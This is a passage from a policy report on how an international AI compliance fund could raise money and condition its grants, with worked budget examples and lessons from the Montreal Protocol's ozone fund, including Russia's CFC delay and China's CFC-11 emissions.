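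Nigeria, India and Argentina would be harder to persuade. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina opposed regulating before harm occurs. Money might pay for an incident-reporting office in any of these countries, but a government that objects to limits in principle would ask a high price for accepting them. These speeches may be opening positions, though, and none of the three governments was responding to a concrete offer.

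China is competing for the same countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the body started a year later with 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries, and that it emphasises technology transfer and development. Mills cites no official list of members, so the count is provisional.

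A rival supplier makes side payments more expensive. In the earlier example, a state needed no payment once eight of its ten partners had joined, because staying out cost it $72 million a year. If China replaced half of the lost trade, staying out would cost only $36 million, and the state would need $34 million to join. Letting countries belong to both bodies and inviting China into the agreement would be a better response than offering larger payments.

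Some useful offers would cost very little. Researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 advanced AI chips, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whom Mills cites. Another 1,000 would cost $24 million at the $24,000 per chip assumed earlier, plus buildings and electricity. A cluster of that size would be tiny compared with those used to train leading models, so it would add little to the risk.

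### Whether any payment could move the United States or China

Almost certainly, no sum of money would bring either country into an agreement it considered harmful. Both can pay for their own regulators and equipment. Each sees leadership in AI as a national priority, and would fear losing military and economic power worth far more than a fund could offer. They would also be natural donors, so any payment to them would come partly from their own money.

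China might accept advanced chips instead of money. It wants the chips that American export controls keep from it, and the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on training. But China would need those chips to catch up if it broke the deal, and the United States could not get them back. Offering access to chips in a data centre abroad would be safer for the United States, because the provider could cut off access, but China would have little reason to rely on computers that a rival could switch off.

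China and the United States have both recently changed policy under trade pressure. In October 2025, China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare-earth materials, which many electronics makers need. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended an expansion of its own export controls. The truce covered trade and included no promise about AI safety. Other countries also have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But both depend on American protection or goodwill, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against the United States.

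Restraint by the other is the most valuable thing either country could receive. A limit on training would be less of a disadvantage to each if its rival observed the same limit, and might even benefit both if they feared an accident. Each would need to be confident that it could detect cheating in time to respond. Each would also need domestic support for a deal, which President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes harder to obtain in the United States. A serious accident could change opinion in both countries faster than any diplomatic offer. A compliance fund could still help by paying for monitoring equipment and neutral inspectors that both sides trust.

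## Raising the money

Even if China and the United States agreed on monitoring equipment and neutral inspectors, somebody would have to pay for them. A compliance fund can raise money from governments, from companies, or from investors who expect repayment. Contributors usually gain some influence over how the fund spends the money, and some sources can disappear within a year.

| Source | Working precedent | Stability | Who gains influence |
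|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions, which members owe under a fixed formula | The UN's regular budget, $3.45 billion for 2026 | High, as long as the largest members pay | Large payers, who can withhold money or leave |
| Voluntary gifts | The International Organization for Migration, 95% of its 2024 budget | Low | Donors, mostly through conditions |
| Fees and levies on industry | A charge on airline tickets for the health agency Unitaid, over $2.5 billion since 2006 | Fairly high if companies can't refuse | The governments that set the rate; companies, if payment is voluntary |
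| Auctioned permits | The EU's carbon market, almost €39 billion in 2024 | Low, because prices swing | Whoever sets the number of permits |
| Bonds backed by donors' pledges | Vaccine bonds, which nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years | High once donors sign, until the money runs out | Donors, when they agree the terms |

### How much a fund might need

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what one for AI would cost. Their annual budgets range from $10 million for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research, to $3 billion for the International Space Station.

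| Function | Estimated cost per year | What money would not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI progress are unreliable |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | States don't want to give up control |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The few countries that make AI chips can set rules without an international body |
| Managing risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Many harms need specialists from other organisations |
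| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outbid governments for chips and staff |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models |

A compliance fund would mainly support the enforcement of standards. The estimate for enforcement covers an organisation's own work, such as writing rules and inspecting sites, so grants to parties would probably be extra. The ozone fund's $695 million for 2027–2029 is about $232 million a year, nearly all of it for grants and the agencies that manage them.

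The ranges are wide enough to hold despite most changes since 2024, but some of the figures behind them are out of date. Curl gives the American testing institute a budget of $10 million and the British one £100 million, or about $132 million. Lee and Hedlin put the budgets at $15 million and nearly $90 million by autumn 2026. The British institute may not have shrunk, because the £100 million was probably the start-up money the government announced in 2023 rather than a yearly budget. The World Health Organization (WHO) has shrunk, though, as the United States left it in January 2026 and its budget for 2026–2027 is about a fifth smaller than first planned.

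Curl also proposes five principles for financing an AI organisation:

- Members should pay by a formula that reflects what they gain from the organisation.
- Members that can't pay should get some leeway, and those that won't pay should face penalties.
- The organisation should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary gift stopped.
- It should have formal rules for gifts that donors restrict to particular purposes.
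- It should earn some income of its own.

### Dividing the bill among governments

Most international organisations that charge their members base the charges on some measure of national income. The UN starts from income, gives poorer countries a discount and caps the largest share at 22%. For 2025–2027, the United States owes 22% of the budget and China 20%. The smallest members owe 0.001% each, which is about $35,000 for 2026.

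Other organisations charge more to members that use the system more. The World Trade Organization divides its budget by share of world trade, and the International Maritime Organization relies mostly on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet. Curl recommends this approach because members are more willing to pay for something that benefits them. But shipowners often register their ships in countries where they don't live, so Panama and Liberia are among the largest payers to the maritime organisation, though they can recover the cost from shipowners through registration fees.

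For AI, the obvious equivalent of tonnage is computing power. The example below divides a $100 million yearly budget in three ways. The income shares are rounded from 2025 economic output figures. The shares of AI computing power are assumptions, because governments publish no official count.

| Payer | By national income | By computing power | By computing power, with a 22% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
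| United States | $26 million | $70 million | $22 million |
| European Union | $18 million | $5 million | $18.7 million |
| China | $17 million | $15 million | $22 million |
| India | $4 million | $1 million | $3.7 million |
| All others | $35 million | $9 million | $33.6 million |

Charging by computing power moves $44 million of the bill to the United States, mostly from countries with few AI chips. This seems fair if the fund exists because of risks that large AI developers create. Poorer countries in particular could argue they should not pay to inspect somebody else's data centres.

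However, a cap like the UN's would undo nearly all of this. If no payer can owe more than 22%, the others have to cover the $48 million shortfall, and each of them except China ends up paying about what it would have paid under a formula based on income. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a formula based on computing power and a low cap.

A formula based on computing power also gives governments a financial reason to hide data centres from inspectors, because in this example a country pays $1 million a year for each percentage point of the world's AI computing power it hosts. The fund could weaken this incentive by calculating dues from chip makers' sales records instead of governments' declarations. It would also have to decide whether a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to an American company counts towards Malaysia's bill or America's.

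None of these sums is large for the countries involved. The United States would object mainly to the obligation to pay. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government that takes this view is unlikely to accept even a small bill from an international body.

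### When members don't pay

A fixed formula does not guarantee that members will pay. At the end of 2025, members owed the UN's regular budget about $1.6 billion, a record, and the United States owed most of it. The United States withdrew from the WHO a few weeks later, reportedly with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

Organisations usually respond to unpaid dues by withdrawing a privilege. A UN member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' dues, as happened to Lebanon in 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms standards, pauses technical assistance. Curl suggests that an AI organisation could suspend access to scientific reports, model evaluations, computing power or emergency help.

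Suspending emergency help or incident warnings for members that haven't paid would be a mistake, because an AI incident that one of them can't contain may spread to countries that have paid. Suspending their votes, or their eligibility for staff posts and supply contracts, would be safer. None of these penalties would deter a large member much, and a member that resents the organisation may welcome expulsion.

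Some members can't pay their dues. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its fees to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and let Greece remain a member. An AI fund would need the same flexibility for poor countries, whose dues would be tiny.

The fund needs a reserve to cover late payments by large members, and how large it must be depends on the formula for contributions. If the United States paid six months late, a fund with an annual budget of $100 million would be $13 million short if it charged members by national income, and $35 million short if it charged them by computing power without a cap. A cap would limit how badly one government can disrupt the fund, which is probably the best argument for having one.

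### Gifts and their conditions

Voluntary contributions are easier to obtain because no government has to commit itself for long. They have become the main income of many organisations and made up over 75% of the WHO's budget when Curl was writing. But donors can cut them, as the United States did in 2025 when it reduced its foreign aid. The International Organization for Migration, which had relied on voluntary contributions for almost all its income, expected to lose about 30% of its donor funding that year and cut thousands of jobs.

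Donors may also influence decisions without cutting their contributions. According to Curl, some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. That explanation is doubtful, since those contributions were small at the time and the WHO also needed China's cooperation to investigate the outbreak. But an AI body would face this kind of pressure constantly, because any finding that a Chinese or American developer had broken the rules would upset one of its two most important members.

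The fund should cover inspections, back-checks and incident warnings entirely from money that donors can't withdraw. If these cost $40 million of a $100 million budget, assessed contributions and compulsory fees have to bring in at least $40 million plus the cost of collecting them. Gifts can pay for work that the fund could postpone, such as an extra training course or a one-off report.

Many donors earmark their gifts, restricting the money to a particular purpose. Staff then spend more time writing separate reports for each donor. Earmarks can also let donors get around the governing body. A donor can pay for a project that the body voted down, and some donors forbid spending in countries they have sanctioned.

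Curl recommends three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. The organisation should require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share of a programme that any one donor can finance, and decide in advance which restrictions it will accept. With a cap of 25%, for example, a programme needs at least four donors. An AI fund might accept money that a donor reserved for incident response, but refuse money reserved for monitoring equipment made in the donor's country or for inspections of one named rival. These rules can reduce funding, because a donor may withhold its money if it can't control how it is used.

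### Charging the industry

An AI organisation could charge companies for its services. Some international bodies already earn money this way. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards that its members sold, and fees and sales covered 20.9% of the ITU's 2024 budget. Curl estimates that an AI body could raise about $10 million a year by charging around 45 companies that can build their own large models roughly $200,000 each for audits. Countries would first have to pass laws requiring these audits. Publicly traded American companies spend an average of $2.2 million a year on complying with one financial reporting law, so the fee would not seem outrageous.

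The $10 million (strictly $9 million) is revenue, and the organisation would have to pay for the audits out of it. By the earlier estimate of two person-years at $300,000 each, a thorough evaluation of one model costs $600,000, three times the $200,000 fee. Auditing 45 companies this thoroughly would cost $27 million, $18 million more than the fees would raise. The fee might pay for a check of documents and procedures. To fund anything else, the organisation would have to charge more for audits than they cost.

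A general levy can raise more because it isn't tied to a service. Participating governments add a small mandatory charge for Unitaid to the price of airline tickets, which has raised an average of about $130 million a year. Companies pay more directly under the oil spill treaties. Any company in a member country that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays into an international compensation fund, in proportion to the amount it received.

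Parties to an AI agreement could copy the oil levy by charging every operator above a certain number of chips. If such operators owned 20 million advanced chips, a levy of $2.50 per chip would raise $50 million a year. An operator with a million chips would pay $2.5 million. The charge would be about 0.03% of a chip's assumed earnings of $8,000 a year in the buyout example, so hardly any operator would have a reason to hide chips or move them abroad.

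A levy on profits would be less reliable. The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide profit. In the first round, some platforms paid nothing because they had reported no profit. An AI developer can likewise spend billions on a dangerous model while losing money, so a levy should depend on computing power or revenue.

The UN Secretary-General's July 2025 report on financing AI capacity suggests a voluntary scheme in which large technology platforms would form a consortium and donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The United Nations presents this as a donation rather than a tax, and compares its possible scale to the Unitaid charge. But a company could leave the consortium after a bad quarter or an unwelcome decision, whereas passengers can't opt out of the Unitaid charge.

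The sum would also depend on what counts as a relevant transaction, which the UN report leaves open. Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had about $2 trillion in revenue in their 2025 financial years. If all of it counted, the five would give between $200 million and $1 billion a year, but much less if only sales of AI services counted.

Industry money can threaten a fund's independence even when companies must pay. American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees to review their products since 1992, and these fees now finance most of that work. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The fees have paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, but critics worry that the agency has become too concerned with speed.

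An AI fund could reduce the risk by fixing the levy for long periods and giving the companies that pay it no say over the budget. It should also refuse earmarks from industry, including free computing time restricted to approved kinds of research. Auditors who depend on the companies they check face a similar problem, but the fund's would be larger because a handful of companies own a large share of the world's AI chips. If one company supplied 40% of the levy, the fund could run short of money when that company declined or moved to a country outside the agreement.

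### Auctioning permits to train models

Companies could also pay for permission to use computing power. In a February 2026 essay on the World Economic Forum's site, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would obtain permits for their runs, partly at auction, and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

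The number of permits would also depend on safety. Suppose a developer wants to use 100 units of computing power and a permit costs $100,000. If independent evaluators find strong safeguards, the regulator might apply a multiplier of 0.8, and the developer would need 80 permits for $8 million. With weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, it would need 150 permits for $15 million. It would therefore save $7 million by being safer, which could pay for a good deal of safety work. (The multipliers and prices are invented.)

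That saving would also give the developer a reason to influence its evaluators, since a lenient report would be worth up to $7 million. The system would work only if the developer neither chose nor paid the evaluators.

Christoph would use the auction revenue to build up auditing and testing in countries that lack them, but does not estimate how much the auctions would raise. The EU's carbon permit auctions have recently raised tens of billions of euros a year, mostly for member states' own budgets. Governments would probably want to keep the revenue from AI permits too, so an agreement would have to set aside a fixed share for the fund before the first auction, while nobody knows how much money the permits will bring in.

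A compliance fund should not rely on such revenue for its daily work. The EU's carbon price fell from almost €30 a tonne in 2008 to below €5 in 2013, partly because regulators had issued too many permits. A similar collapse hurt the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. The fund received 2% of the credits from most projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, the same scheme that paid factories to destroy HFC-23. A credit sold for more than €20 in 2008 and for less than €1 by the end of 2012. The fund earned only a little over $200 million from these sales and came to depend on government donations.

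If regulators stopped all large training runs after a serious accident, auctions of AI permits would raise nothing, although inspectors would be busier than ever. A levy on chips would still raise money, since the chips would still exist.

Christoph acknowledges that computing power is not the same as harm, and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the threshold. He also warns that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private companies. He replies that carbon markets and bank regulation have similar flaws and still work better than charging nothing. The comparison with carbon markets is imperfect because each tonne of emissions does much the same damage, while one badly run AI project could do more harm than all the others combined.

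### Borrowing against future pledges

Bonds let a fund spend donors' money sooner, but they don't create new money. With vaccine bonds, donor countries sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank manages the sale of bonds to investors, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, can spend the proceeds at once. The donors' payments later repay the investors.

If donors pledged $50 million a year to an AI fund for ten years, the fund could borrow about $386 million today at 5% interest and repay it from the pledges. The remaining $114 million of the donors' $500 million would pay the interest. In practice the fund would borrow somewhat less, in case a donor paid late. The pledges protect the fund from later changes of government, since a new minister can't easily cancel one that investors are counting on.

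Bonds suit early, one-time costs, such as developing tamper-evident equipment or building secure inspection rooms, but not salaries. A fund that spent the $386 million on inspectors in its first four years would have nothing left to pay them in the fifth, and donors would still owe money for six more years.

The United Nations suggests bonds for training programmes and for large projects such as data centres. Buildings and power lines might last long enough to justify 20 years of payments, but AI chips won't. If the chips were useful for only five years, donors would spend the other 15 paying for equipment nobody used.

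The same report also mentions debt relief. A creditor could cancel $30 million of a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI skills or equipment. This works when the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was going to default, cancelling the debt frees no cash, and the government would have to find the $30 million somewhere else.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

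The UN has spent two years planning a fund that could use several of these sources. It would build countries' general ability to use and develop AI, and countries could qualify without accepting international safety rules.

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's expert High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". It found that no existing fund had both the size and the mandate to do this. That month, member states used the Global Digital Compact to ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page records. They did not ask for assessed contributions, so the plan depended on donations from the start.

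António Guterres's report on the options, delivered in July 2025, proposes an initial commitment of $1–3 billion for skills, computing power, data, AI models and national strategies. The money would go mainly to countries in the lowest two of the report's five tiers of AI capacity. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them move from the bottom tier to the next, where they could more easily get development loans. The main source would be gifts from governments and foundations, possibly supplemented by the companies' donations and bonds.

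The United Nations had reason to be careful about promises. In early 2025, an African AI summit had resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, but several announcements of this kind left the source of the money unclear. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recently announced programmes.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. He called this less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest, such as Amazon, whose 2025 revenue was more than 200 times the target. In Shanghai that July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund and asked governments to support it, according to Global Issues' *AI must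 be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026).

In November, at Bridgetown, Guterres was still describing the fund as something he had proposed, according to WAM. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, but press reports mention no sum or donor. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was speaking about AI safety more broadly, not this fund, when he told Goldberg that ideas from Bridgetown could lead to action at three meetings in 2027: the Global Dialogue in May, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in December.

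The fund would partly overlap with a compliance fund. One hope in the 2025 report is that better skills would help legislators and regulators write good rules, and Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* describes the fund as a way to build institutions that can oversee AI. According to UN News, the framework on AI risks that Guterres called for at Bridgetown would also include support so that every country can carry out its measures. This support comes closest to paying for compliance, but member states have yet to negotiate the measures.

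A small part of the Global Fund could do a lot for compliance. The hypothetical small state in the section on regulators needed $900,000 over three years for a reporting law, two officers and access to a testing office. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. Giving each of them the same package would cost about $83 million, less than 3% of the $3 billion target. This spending would still leave out the countries with the most to inspect, since a state that hosts dozens of large data centres is unlikely to be in the bottom two tiers.

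## Releasing, withholding and recovering payments

A compliance fund that keeps paying parties that break the rules will lose its donors, but one that stops paying at the first missed target may ruin the regulators it has spent years building up. The ozone fund has faced both risks since the 1990s, and its contracts provide a detailed example of how to make grants depend on results.

### Who votes on the money

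The ozone fund's Executive Committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee* require a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing-country members and most of the developed-country members. With all 14 members voting, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. The United States, one of the seven donor members the Ozone Secretariat lists for 2025, therefore can't block a grant alone. The chair alternates between the two groups every year.

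Under the Central African Forest Initiative's rules (CAFI 2016), only board members that have paid into its trust fund, plus a UN representative, can vote on how to spend the money. Donors may give more readily when they have this much control, but a government that loses its grant can easily conclude that they wanted to save money or punish it for something else.

The default when a vote fails matters as much as who votes. Four recipient members can protect an ally that has broken the rules if payments continue until the board stops them, and four donors can cut off funding to a party that has followed the rules if each payment needs approval. An AI fund could avoid both problems by automatically pausing part of a grant when inspectors report a serious breach, and ending the pause after 60 days unless the board confirms it.

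Dividing seats between donors and recipients may also leave out the states that matter most. The United States and China host the leading AI developers, and both might be donors or receive nothing. An AI fund might give states that host large data centres their own group of seats, although a third group with a veto would make deadlock more likely.

### Separating verification from payment

The ozone regime has a separate Implementation Committee, which the parties set up in 1992. It examines possible non-compliance and advises the full meeting of the parties on how to respond, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–24 May 2021* (2021). The committee doesn't control the fund's grants.

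There are good reasons to separate funding from judging compliance. A body that hands out money is under pressure to spend it. For example, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (December 2025) called the unspent budget of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund a missed opportunity. Officials who approved a grant also have a reason to call it a success. Donors, however, have an incentive to find breaches, because each one could save them money.

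The two bodies can still share evidence. When Armenia wanted to change its HFC baseline, the Implementation Committee found Armenia's data insufficient. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, the committee invited Armenia either to send more data by 31 March 2026 or to ask that the fund's own verification include the baseline years.

In practice, verification is not fully separate from the work being verified. Under China's 2011–2015 agreement to cut HCFCs, the World Bank chose the independent body that verified the country's total use, and had to consult China about the choice. It also ran the plan for polyurethane foam, for which it was due $5.3 million in fees. An AI agreement should let its verification body choose the inspectors, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't choose its own auditor.

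### The life of a grant

The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* shows how the ozone fund releases money. The fund agreed in principle to pay $270 million, plus about $20 million in agency fees, in return for China holding its use of HCFCs at the starting level in 2013 and 2014 and cutting it by 10% in 2015. These limits are measured in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer.

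To receive a tranche, China had to meet these conditions, normally eight weeks before the committee met, or twelve for requests above $5 million:

- It had met its national limits in every year for which data were due, and an independent body had verified this.
- It had a working system of licences and quotas. (This condition applied from late 2012.)
- Inspectors had checked a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted in the year under review. Together these lines had to account for at least 10% of the HCFC use that the sector had eliminated that year.
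- It had made significant progress with earlier work, paid out more than 20% of the previous tranche, and submitted a plan for the next stage.

If China missed a limit "for any reason", it lost its entitlement to further payments. The committee could restart them on a new schedule once China had met all its overdue obligations. It could also reduce the grant by $160 for every ODP kilogram above the limit, in each year of the breach. That was twice the average grant of about $80 per kilogram, as the agreement funded the elimination of about 3,386 ODP tonnes. China would have lost $40 million, as much as the final tranche, for exceeding its 2015 limit by 1.5%.

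However, this penalty was much weaker because the committee considered each tranche at its last meeting of the year, before that year's data were due.

| Tranche | Scheduled grant | Share of total | Latest national limit that could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $127.0 million | 47% | None |
| 2012 | $32.9 million | 12% | None |
| 2013 | $37.8 million | 14% | None |
| 2014 | $32.4 million | 12% | 2013: 18,865 ODP tonnes |
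| 2015 | $39.9 million | 15% | 2014: 18,865 ODP tonnes |
| After the last tranche | $0 | 0% | 2015: 16,979 ODP tonnes |

Almost three-quarters of the money was due before anyone could check whether China had met a national limit, and all of it was due before anyone could check whether China had made the 10% cut. China had to return any money left over at the end, but the agreement has no clause for recovering money already spent. The fund's main leverage was its control over the next grant, since this agreement covered only the first stage of the phase-out.

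The large first payment was still reasonable, because factories need new equipment before they can use less HCFC. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the fund has since asked countries to leave at least 10% of their servicing-sector money for the last tranche of a plan. Holding this money back helps only if countries receive it after the last check.

Yearly limits also need to be strict enough that countries have to change what they do to meet them. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), 69 of the 84 approved HFC plans set a 2029 target above the country's average use in 2020–2022. Some of these countries would have used much more by 2029 without a plan, but others could collect their tranches without changing much.

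An AI fund could pay a $4 million grant to a regulator in stages: $1.6 million at the start, $600,000 after each of three yearly inspections, and the last $600,000 a year after the project ended. A poor government might be unable to wait for that last sum, so the fund could put it towards the next grant. The fund could also keep ownership of equipment until the final inspection, because it is much easier to take back a testing server than to recover money spent on salaries.

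### Russia's missed deadline

In 1995, before its non-compliance began, Russia joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that the five countries might not meet their obligations (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision VII/19*). These countries counted as developed, so they had until the end of that year to phase out CFCs and had no access to the ozone fund. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) calls Russia's expected failure a most serious challenge to the regime, partly because Russia supplied these chemicals to many other countries.

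The parties kept aid available but made it conditional. Russia had to report on its progress every year, and from July 1996 it exported ozone-damaging chemicals only to developing-country parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The Implementation Committee then found that Russia had broken the rules in 1996. The parties noted its considerable progress and kept aid conditional, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In a later decision, they issued a formal caution and agreed to continue aid and treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it met commitments with set deadlines.

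The Global Environment Facility (GEF) approved $60 million to help Russian industries that used ozone-depleting chemicals switch to substitutes, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia made only about 9% of the world's CFCs by then, but it had almost half the world's production capacity and could have increased its output quickly. Donors therefore also paid seven producers to close, and Russian and international experts monitored the closures, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. The government banned production from 20 December 2000, five years after the original deadline.

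Other former Soviet states had to join the Montreal Protocol before they could get funding. At the 1995 meeting, the head of the UN Environment Programme urged those that had not ratified the Protocol and its amendments to do so quickly so that they would become eligible for GEF money, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

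Conditional aid worked fairly well here, though Russia's economic collapse had already reduced demand for the chemicals. Russia admitted the problem early, and the donors had only seven producers to watch. An AI fund would be in a similar position if a government reported that it couldn't yet inspect a handful of large data centres. The fund could keep paying as long as the government met dated steps, such as passing an inspection law by March and completing the first visits by September.

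### The return of CFC-11

A more serious breach came to light after the ozone fund had already paid for phasing out CFCs. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end its CFC production. Many Chinese companies also received money to stop using CFCs and HCFCs, according to NRDC's *Chilling News*. China reported that it had phased out CFCs by 2010.

In May 2018, American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, had fallen steadily until 2012 and then only about half as fast. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries reported almost no production. In 2019, scientists used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the unexpected emissions to eastern China. They couldn't locate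 the rest because there were too few measuring stations. A 2022 study also pointed to western and tropical Asia, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The atmospheric studies could trace the emissions to a region but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, therefore contacted Chinese foam businesses undercover. More than 85% of those it surveyed confirmed that they used CFC-11, according to its *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

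*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the breach escaped notice. Regulators watched about 50 licensed chemical producers closely, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms. Sellers mixed CFC-11 into a ready-made liquid, so inspectors could detect it only by testing the liquid. Inspectors also weren't looking for a chemical that industry had supposedly given up.

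According to EIA, some firms went back to the illegal foam chemical because stricter building standards in 2012 and the start of the HCFC-141b phase-out in 2013 pushed up the price of legal ones. The fund's agreement with China for 2011–2015 included $73 million to reduce HCFCs in polyurethane foam. If EIA is right, the fund's payments for phasing out HCFCs helped make it profitable to return to the chemical phased out before them. Verification under the agreement covered HCFCs, so it could confirm that a factory had stopped using them but not what it used instead.

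China at first called EIA's accusations baseless, but it investigated them. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten. They also found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. This was tiny compared with the estimated emissions, and EIA pointed out that the findings didn't explain their scale. China then admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It ran a second national campaign in 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors, and offered rewards to informants. Global CFC-11 emissions dropped sharply between 2018 and 2019.

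Yang notes that China avoided any formal attribution or penalty. At one meeting, Japan warned that it might struggle to keep supporting the fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. The parties asked for more research and an overview of how the fund checks compliance with its agreements. China reported on its reforms to the fund's committee. It had good reason to cooperate because it was still receiving HCFC money, though nobody can separate that motive from concern for its reputation.

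Improving detection has taken much longer. In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess sites for new measuring stations. In June 2025 the fund's committee discussed how to pay for atmospheric monitoring and asked its staff for further work, according to the Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025). Later that year, more than seven years after the first study, the parties asked the committee to consider funding pilot projects, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

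An AI fund should keep paying for inspections after its last grant to a company, including surprise checks for practices that should have stopped. It should also pay outsiders who find violations, because inspectors can't detect AI violations from a chemical trace in the air. If a stricter rule makes monitored computing power more expensive, inspectors should expect some operators to move to unmonitored chips and should check for this.

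### When officials misuse the money

A party can meet every target even while its officials steal grant money. In Zambia in 2009, a whistleblower reported embezzlement at the health ministry, and Sweden and the Netherlands suspended their health aid. The Global Fund's own auditors also found serious problems. In 2010 the Fund moved its grants from the ministry to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) so that patients wouldn't lose their treatment. UNDP also helped the ministry rebuild its financial management, and the ministry later resumed managing the grants.

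The Global Fund could do this because UNDP was able to buy medicines and pay clinics in Zambia. Similarly, another country's institute could take over some of an AI regulator's work, such as testing models or reading data-centre records, while a small national office kept the legal powers.

### Cutting aid without losing the regulator

Withholding money punishes a government, but it often affects the regulator first. Suppose an agreement requires 100 visits a year, and a regulator has posts for ten inspectors who can each make ten. The fund pays for six of these posts. Two inspectors leave for private companies and the regulator can't replace them, so it makes only 80 visits.

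If the fund cuts its grant by the same percentage as the shortfall, it withdraws 20%, or the pay of 1.2 inspectors. The regulator then manages 68 visits, which leads to a 32% cut. If this continues, visits settle at 50 and the shortage grows from two inspectors to five, although nobody at the regulator did anything wrong.

The parties furthest from compliance may have no grant to lose. In 2026, five countries reported using more HFCs than their limits allowed. EIA notes that the two with the largest excess, Cabo Verde and Mali, had no approved plan for cutting HFCs, so the fund had no HFC payment to withhold from them. Helping these countries get a plan approved would do more good than threatening them.

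A fund can limit the damage by protecting essential work, sending money through a third party, or making cuts in stages. The proposed responses in the table combine these approaches.

| What inspectors or auditors find | What the fund stops | What continues | How the party gets the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator misses a target because it lacks staff | New equipment and expansion | Salaries and the incident-reporting line | It agrees a new plan with dated steps, and may borrow staff |
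| Officials misuse a grant | Every payment through their office | Essential services, through an outside agency | It repays the money and passes an independent audit |
| The government neglects a duty that costs little | A quarter of the grant, rising every three months | Salaries and the incident-reporting line | It carries out the duty |
| The government hides a serious breach | Everything except incident warnings | Incident warnings, because other countries need them too | It lets inspectors examine the site and ends the breach |

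Each of these protections has a drawback. A government that knows the fund will always pay for incident reporting may spend its own money elsewhere. An outside agency charges a fee, and the national office may learn little while the agency does its work. Gradual cuts give a dishonest government time to finish what it is hiding, so the last row has no stages.

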